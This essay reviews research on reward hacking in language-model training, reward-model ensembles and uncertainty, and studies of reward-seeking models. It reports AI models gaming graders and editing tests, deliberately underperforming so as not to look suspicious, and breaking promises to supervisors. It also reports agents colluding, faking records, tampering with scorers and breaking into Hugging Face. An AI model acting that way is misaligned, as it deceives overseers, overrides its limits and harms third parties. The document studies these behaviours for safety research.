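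The formula assumes that someone can supply a useful distribution p. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, but others have tested related methods, mostly on small language models.

Banerjee and colleagues multiplied the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its score, so that the policy stayed closer to the starting model where the reward models disagreed. They used their ten reward models to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 80 times with this method and 80 times without it, then scored the results with a larger reward model. The method made training more reliable, cutting the share of runs that ended up worse than the starting model from 29% to 5%, but it hardly changed the average score (0.34 against 0.31, a difference within chance).

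They repeated the test with two newer models and with scores from prompted language models, which gave each text a range instead of a single number. The share of bad runs fell in all six combinations, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 48% to 41% in the worst. But they defined the true reward as the middle of the range, which guaranteed that the scores were correct on average.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) uses a single reward model. In its form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. The paper's method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the reward model's final layer would have to change to move an answer to the other side of the average. It then multiplies the answer's influence on training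 by 1 − ε/Δ, where Δ is this distance and ε sets how cautious the method is. With ε = 1, an answer with Δ = 4 keeps three quarters of its influence. An answer with Δ = 0.5 has its influence multiplied by −1, so training changes its probability in the opposite direction.

They compared SignCert-PO with ordinary training, with an ensemble of three reward models that used Coste's variance penalty, and with AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from one reward model and optimises against a pessimistic reward. The figures are the percentages of answers that a stronger judge model preferred to a human-written one:

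| | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary training | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
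| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The ensemble did worse than ordinary training on all four summarising tests and better on both instruction tests. Its members were smaller than the single reward model to keep the total size similar, but larger members did not help with Pythia 1B. SignCert-PO came first in every column except the second, where a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%. SignCert-PO's advantage was greatest when the reward model was small or had little data. It still needed a KL penalty, since quality collapsed when Ono and colleagues made the penalty very small. They used the judge model to choose the settings for every method, which a developer without access to the true reward could not do.

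*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the uncertainty into the reward model itself. The model describes each answer by a set of weighted factors, and both the factors and their weights have probability distributions. The spread in the factors represents ambiguity in people's preferences, and the spread in the weights represents the model's own uncertainty. The prior pushes most factors and weights towards zero, which discourages reliance on superficial features.

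Using Gemma 2B, a small language model, and 40,000 comparisons, it predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences, against 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, it scored 83.6%, against 70.3% for the ordinary model and 72.2% for the ensemble. On a test where the worse answers were deliberately longer, the correlation between an answer's length and its score fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

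Duan and colleagues then used a larger version to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the trained model and the starting model. On average, they preferred the trained model's answer in 51% of pairs and rated 18% as ties. This shows that the training helped, but the human comparison did not include a model trained with an ordinary reward model. The smaller number of factors might also have contributed as much to the gains in accuracy as the uncertainty did.

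Combining reward models can help even if nothing measures their disagreement. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, trained a reward model with eight partly specialised components and averaged these into a single network. On TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), policies trained against this network generally got higher scores from a gold model than policies trained against ensembles of four reward models. Their gold scores still fell after peaking. The gold model was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors.

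*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) tested a simulated navigation agent that divided each action's estimated value by a number that grew with both the agent's own uncertainty and the disagreement among three simulated annotators. In a grid with three traps that gave a misleading reward, visits to the traps fell by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. But the agent's average reward also fell, from 166 to 1.2. Reaching the goal was worth 10, so the agent may often have missed it. Singha also assumes that the reward is most likely to be wrong where the agent or the annotators are most uncertain, an assumption that fails when errors are shared.

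### Errors that every member shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of an ensemble's scores can reveal an error common to all its members. Let q be an answer's true quality and eⱼ the error of member j, so that the member's score is q + eⱼ. Now add any amount h to the quality and subtract it from every error:

(q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ

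If three reward models each give a long answer 8, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3, with all three models overrating long answers by 5. The scores and every measure of their disagreement are the same in both cases, so the pessimistic formula gives the answer 8 either way.

To see how much an ensemble can help, split each error into a shared part c and an individual part uⱼ, all independent of each other. With J members,

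variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Adding reward models to an ensemble reduces only the part of its error that is specific to individual models, which is also the only part that shows up as disagreement. The models can therefore agree closely but share a large error, or disagree a lot but have an accurate average.

Afrin and Shihab estimated that four real judge models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. If the four judges' errors have equal variance and every pair is equally correlated, that correlation is about 0.56, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 1.8 independent ones.

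Harder optimisation makes the remaining error matter more. Afrin and Shihab show that when an ensemble picks the best of K answers, the expected loss in quality relative to the truly best answer is at most 2√(2v log K), where v limits the size of the errors in the ensemble's average score. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises this limit by a factor of about 1.7. Enlarging the ensemble can lower v, but it doesn't remove the error its members share.

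They also compared ways of combining five judges, using 120 maths problems and 32 attempts at each from a small language model. The plain average selected a correct answer for 10% of the problems, the best single judge for 7.5%, and four other rules for between 9.2% and 10.8%. None of the four clearly beat the plain average. Across all possible groups, five judges together did about 3 percentage points better than single judges.

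*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a direct case of exploitation. Several language models jointly scored a policy's solutions to school maths problems whose answers the experimenters could check. The group's scores rose more smoothly than a single evaluator's. But the share of correct answers improved only early on, then fell while the reward kept rising, as it had with one evaluator. The policy had apparently learned to get high scores from all the evaluators for wrong answers.

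*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembling reduces reward hacking if the members' errors average to zero. It adds that developers often build all the members from one base model, which can give them the same mistaken preferences. Using different base models, data and kinds of evidence should therefore help more than adding similar members.

Finding an error that the ensemble's members share requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks the answer to a maths problem. A stronger reward model is a less reliable check because it has errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab compared two such models from different families, neither of them in the ensembles. The correlation between their scores was 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to favour opposite answers. Most of the experiments above used a stronger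 model as the true reward, so their results outside maths depend on that model's accuracy.

### Does this protect against a wrong objective?

Allowing for a reward model's uncertainty protects against some wrong objectives. When there is little data and the candidate rewards disagree about an answer, training can avoid answers that only a few of them rate highly. But if every member of an ensemble overrates long answers, no candidate reward gives training a reason to be cautious about them. The garden robot had the same problem when it gave Harm a probability of zero.

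A reward model's uncertainty is also about what raters would choose, which may differ from what people want. Suppose raters consistently prefer answers that flatter them. Collecting more comparisons would make every model in the ensemble more confident that flattery is good, and the penalty for uncertainty on flattering answers would shrink. Developers would need a different kind of evidence to correct this, such as whether people were still glad of the advice a month later.

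When raters disagree, a variance penalty steers the policy away from answers that divide people, including some that a minority badly needs. That may be reasonable, but it is a decision about whose preferences count, and the developer would still have to make it even with more accurate uncertainty estimates.

All these methods allow for uncertainty during training, but the trained model need not do so. At β = 1, an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 8 gets the same effective reward as one that every member scores at 2.4. The policy receives only that number, which doesn't show that the members disagreed about the first answer. As Turner and colleagues found with an agent waiting to hear its goal, uncertainty can shape behaviour through a single known reward. Whatever the trained model comes to aim at, it has no distribution over rewards to update when a user objects, and no reason to ask a question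 unless training also rewarded asking.

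## Do trained language models know their reward, guess at it or ignore it?

A language model tuned with reinforcement learning could have learned to do its tasks without learning anything about its grader (the reward model or testing program that scored its answers). It could also have learned to work out what the grader checks and aim for that.

### Turner's case against reward as the goal

Alex Turner, who objected to Cohen's argument that advanced agents would seize control of their reward, set out the case in 2022. It starts from what reward does during training. A simple training rule is:

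change in the network's weights = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here r is the score of answer y to prompt x, b is the average score, and α is a small step size. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. The score only determines how far the weights move and whether the move makes the answer more or less likely, so the rule does not give the network a desire for r.

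The training rule strengthens whatever computation produced the answer. Suppose the filing robot's owner trains it by pressing a button each time it puts papers in the drawer. While the robot files, its network processes paper and drawers, so training strengthens habits such as picking up any paper on the desk. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it could press the button itself. But that would only train it to press buttons, so a robot that has come to care about filing has a reason not to do it.

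Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce something that aims for reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the drawer is the only red object in the room, selecting for reward also selects for putting paper in red objects. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up maximising its reward, but they assume that it tries everything often enough. If they applied to people, everyone would end up taking the most rewarding drug in the world, even if they had never come across it.

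Turner has since given up part of the argument. He had assumed that a network knows nothing about reward early in training, so it would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But language models have already learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a "reward optimizer", a system that reliably prefers reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward. A model that copies the expected answers to a test into its code doesn't count, because it has found an unintended solution and left the reward signal alone. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on a series of tasks meant to lead it towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

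### Which aims training would favour

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) accept that reward shapes habits and ask which habits it would favour. In their model, a pattern in the network gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it.

For example, suppose developers score a coding agent on 100 tests, five of which are wrong. An agent that writes correct code passes 95, while one that tries to pass every test, even the wrong ones, passes all 100, so training favours the second agent. If every test were right, both would pass all 100, and training would favour neither.

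| What the model aims at | Why it scores well in training | What it might do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or something closely tied to it | It works out what each grader rewards | Keep trying to satisfy whatever resembles a grader |
| A long-term goal of its own | High scores let it keep its influence | Seek power to pursue the goal |
| Many narrow aims and habits | Each suits some of the training tasks | Almost anything, depending on the habits |
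| What the developers intended | The grader rewards it, except where the grader is wrong | What the developers intended |

Models with any of the first three kinds of aim could get the highest possible score, so we can't tell from the score which kind a model has. Varied training tasks favour general aims, because a model with narrow habits may have none that suit a new task. If it can still work out what would score well, training will strengthen its reliance on that knowledge. But if developers use only a few kinds of grader, a few habits may be enough.

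Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect models to reach the highest possible score. Many models never learn certain exploits because they don't try them during training. Developers also test models before release and can reject one that takes obvious bait. Mallen later added, in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, that their account leaves out how a model might change its aims by reflecting on them. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like that of a system that wants to do well in training and tests.

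### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that tries to satisfy its developers behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy its grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed models' beliefs about what the developers want and what the grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

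The researchers trained models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that presented the grader's preferences as fact. They didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might not believe them or might realise that it was being tested. The documents described what the grader and other parties wanted, but never how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

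One preference concerned two ways to build a list in the programming language Python, a compact expression called a comprehension or a longer loop. Suppose a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues saw models make this kind of inference in early trials, so they gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader liked comprehensions and users liked loops. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, then:

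gap = R(grader likes comprehensions, users like loops) − R(grader likes loops, users like comprehensions)

A positive gap means the model followed the grader over the users. For most comparisons, they converted each rate to log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't go much lower or higher. They repeated the test with two other coding-style choices, and with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law in place of the users.

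Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method nearly always identified the right party. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

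They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement-learning run that made OpenAI's o3 model more capable but included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, copies of later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whichever party it was set against. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The rise was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain in two of the four main sets of tasks.

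In one test that involved more than style, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
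|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint thus usually went against what it believed its developer's leadership wanted. In one transcript, chosen by Højmark and colleagues as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, and it made the promise and broke it. The pattern was similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

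Redwood Research also supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. In the comprehension test, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned these cheats, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than how to edit a test.

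The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They also do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* compared o3 with two of its checkpoints, and readers discussing it online noted that the released model had scored lower for reward-seeking. They attributed the lower score to safety training, which may have removed the tendency or hidden it.

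Højmark and colleagues' definition is broader than Turner's because it covers a model that pleases the grader only to avoid retraining. Their experiments also never offered reward without a finished task. The results therefore don't refute Turner's prediction, but they show that some trained models don't ignore the grader. These models didn't exactly know their reward, since the researchers could give them a false belief about it and they would act on it.

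### Thinking about the grader without being told to

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines what models write when they reason before answering. It defines "metagaming" as reasoning about how a task is scored or overseen, rather than about the task itself. The version on OpenAI's research site reports that metagaming increased during training for greater capability in o3 and newer models, across safety tests, capability tests and games. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that a related tendency also grew, with signs that the model suspected a test rising from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of the o3 run.

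Højmark and colleagues collected further cases from 2026, several of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader checked and tailored its work to match. A version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

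Some of this reasoning doesn't appear in the written text. A monitor of Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Researchers found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones. When they suppressed its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is better evidence than a remark about reward in the model's reasoning, which might just be a loose way of talking about doing well.

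Thinking about a grader can also be harmless. A programmer who asks what a hidden test will check may be trying to understand an unclear request. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a sceptical post about this evidence, quotes a reply in which the researchers said that metagaming "does not in itself cause harm" and that successful reward hacking had remained very rare across the training environments. But a comment on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes models that were inclined to take a harmful action and convinced themselves that their developers really wanted it.

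### When training rewards breaking the rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, deliberately produced this kind of rationalisation. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, to follow a written constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The last two were easy to measure because the original model rarely showed either preference. After this training, the models nearly always picked the American company and the listed cheese.

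The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rule against harm, but only when a harmful request was disguised as a mathematics problem. After 60 training steps, the share of these requests to which the original gpt-oss-20b gave seriously harmful answers had risen from 8% to 82%. Models with character training had reached 60% by then, and caught up by step 120. Even when the researchers kept rewarding obedience to the constitution on other prompts, the rate reached 65%.

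Character training had a clearer effect on how the models explained their answers. The character-trained models argued before 92% of their harmful answers that their rules did not apply, for instance because the weapon was small. The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. Reminding the character-trained models of their constitution did not make them refuse again.

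In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for exploiting badly designed coding tasks. On one set of impossible programming problems, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, and automatic monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating. They still cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike those in training, so some of their character had survived. Giving the models reasons for the rules made little difference.

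Training may have strengthened a habit of answering disguised requests, as Turner's account would predict, without these models ever thinking about a grader. The character-trained models may have used what they knew of their rules to justify answering. If so, a model can have a detailed account of what people want, and even keep consulting it, while reward determines its behavior.

### One model, three scores

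METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, ran into the same problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

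METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol submitted preliminary answers designed to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
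|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating doesn't fix this, because it removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR was mainly testing ability, so its results don't show whether Sol was pursuing a high score or just found the easiest way to produce something that looked like an answer.

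METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misbehaviour was so easy to see, and that OpenAI had reported other incidents from its own monitoring. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### The Hugging Face incident

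In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. Each agent had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from a target program by using a specific security flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

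*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened and attributes about 95% of the activity to an unreleased OpenAI research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the investigators work at METR, and the third is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

The messages began on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked others for help. Within hours, the agents had found how to work out the flag for any task without breaking into the target. They could have submitted it, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained it. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Their instructions also said that any approach other than breaking in would fail.

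The agents therefore spent days trying to make cheating look legitimate. Some tried to swap the target for an easier one, some to tamper with the scorer, and others to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contain faked results, all of them apparently small tests of the technique. These efforts led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of earlier runs that would show how the scorer worked. They got in with login details that someone had exposed online, then found security flaws that let them get further into the company's systems.

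The investigators used an AI system to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared computers or login details | 66 |
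| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| To reset their target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason seemed to be learning about the scorer. For about 30, it seemed to be finding solutions or records, though in some of these, another reason for finding the records may have been to get clues about scoring.

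### Unsure of the scorer, clear about the rules

Some of the agents reasoned carefully about the scorer. One was more than 90% confident in the flag it had, and decided against adding a second trick to its submission because it judged that the trick would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin the submission in over 20%. Others set up programs to report how the scorer behaved after they had submitted their answers, so that the remaining agents could learn from it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne had predicted that advanced agents would investigate where their reward came from. These agents did so, although they were studying a test score and not necessarily a training reward.

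The agents were uncertain about how they would be scored, but few seem to have had much doubt about what the people running the test wanted. Agents often wrote that their approach was not the intended one, and the investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

A small calculation shows why this kind of uncertainty doesn't lead an agent to consult people. Suppose an agent with an impossible task believes there is a 60% chance that the scorer will read the record of its work. It can cheat openly, disguise the cheating, or report that the task is impossible. The numbers are its chances of passing:

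| | Scorer reads the record (60%) | Scorer does not (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat openly | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Disguise the cheating | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Report that the task is impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that wants to pass should disguise its cheating. If it could first find out what the scorer does, it would pass with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70, so it has something to gain by investigating. The testers would rather have an honest report than either kind of cheating. An agent that wants to serve them should therefore report that the task is impossible, whatever the scorer does, and has nothing to gain by investigating. Both agents are uncertain and can use Bayes' rule correctly, but the first has no reason to ask the testers what they want unless their answer would help it pass.

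### Evidence that points the other way

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, so not all of them behaved as if they cared only about their own scores. Several of these thought they had already disqualified themselves and so had little to lose, but one gave up a large remaining budget after others urged it to. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training, which might explain why they helped. Mallen and Shlegeris's third kind of model, which has many narrow aims and habits, fits this behaviour better than a pure reward-seeker does.

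Some agents also held back on ethical grounds. One noticed what the others were doing to Hugging Face, called it malicious and decided not to take part. Another kept using stolen login details but would not restart or delete the company's machines, because of the "huge ethical risks". A third asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and a fourth vetoed this as manipulation of a real person. This fourth agent had itself found the login details and one of the security flaws used in the attack.

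Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack joined in. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that actually alerted anyone. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

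These agents also don't seem to have wanted power for its own sake. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months before the Hugging Face incident, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of none that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. Investigators of the incident found that the agents often thought about evading automatic checks but seldom about hiding from people.

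The investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at events between 7 and 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing. They did not check the classification of motives in detail. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI had withdrawn the main model even from its own researchers, so the investigators couldn't change the model's beliefs about the scorer, as Højmark and colleagues had done with o3, to see whether it would still have attacked.
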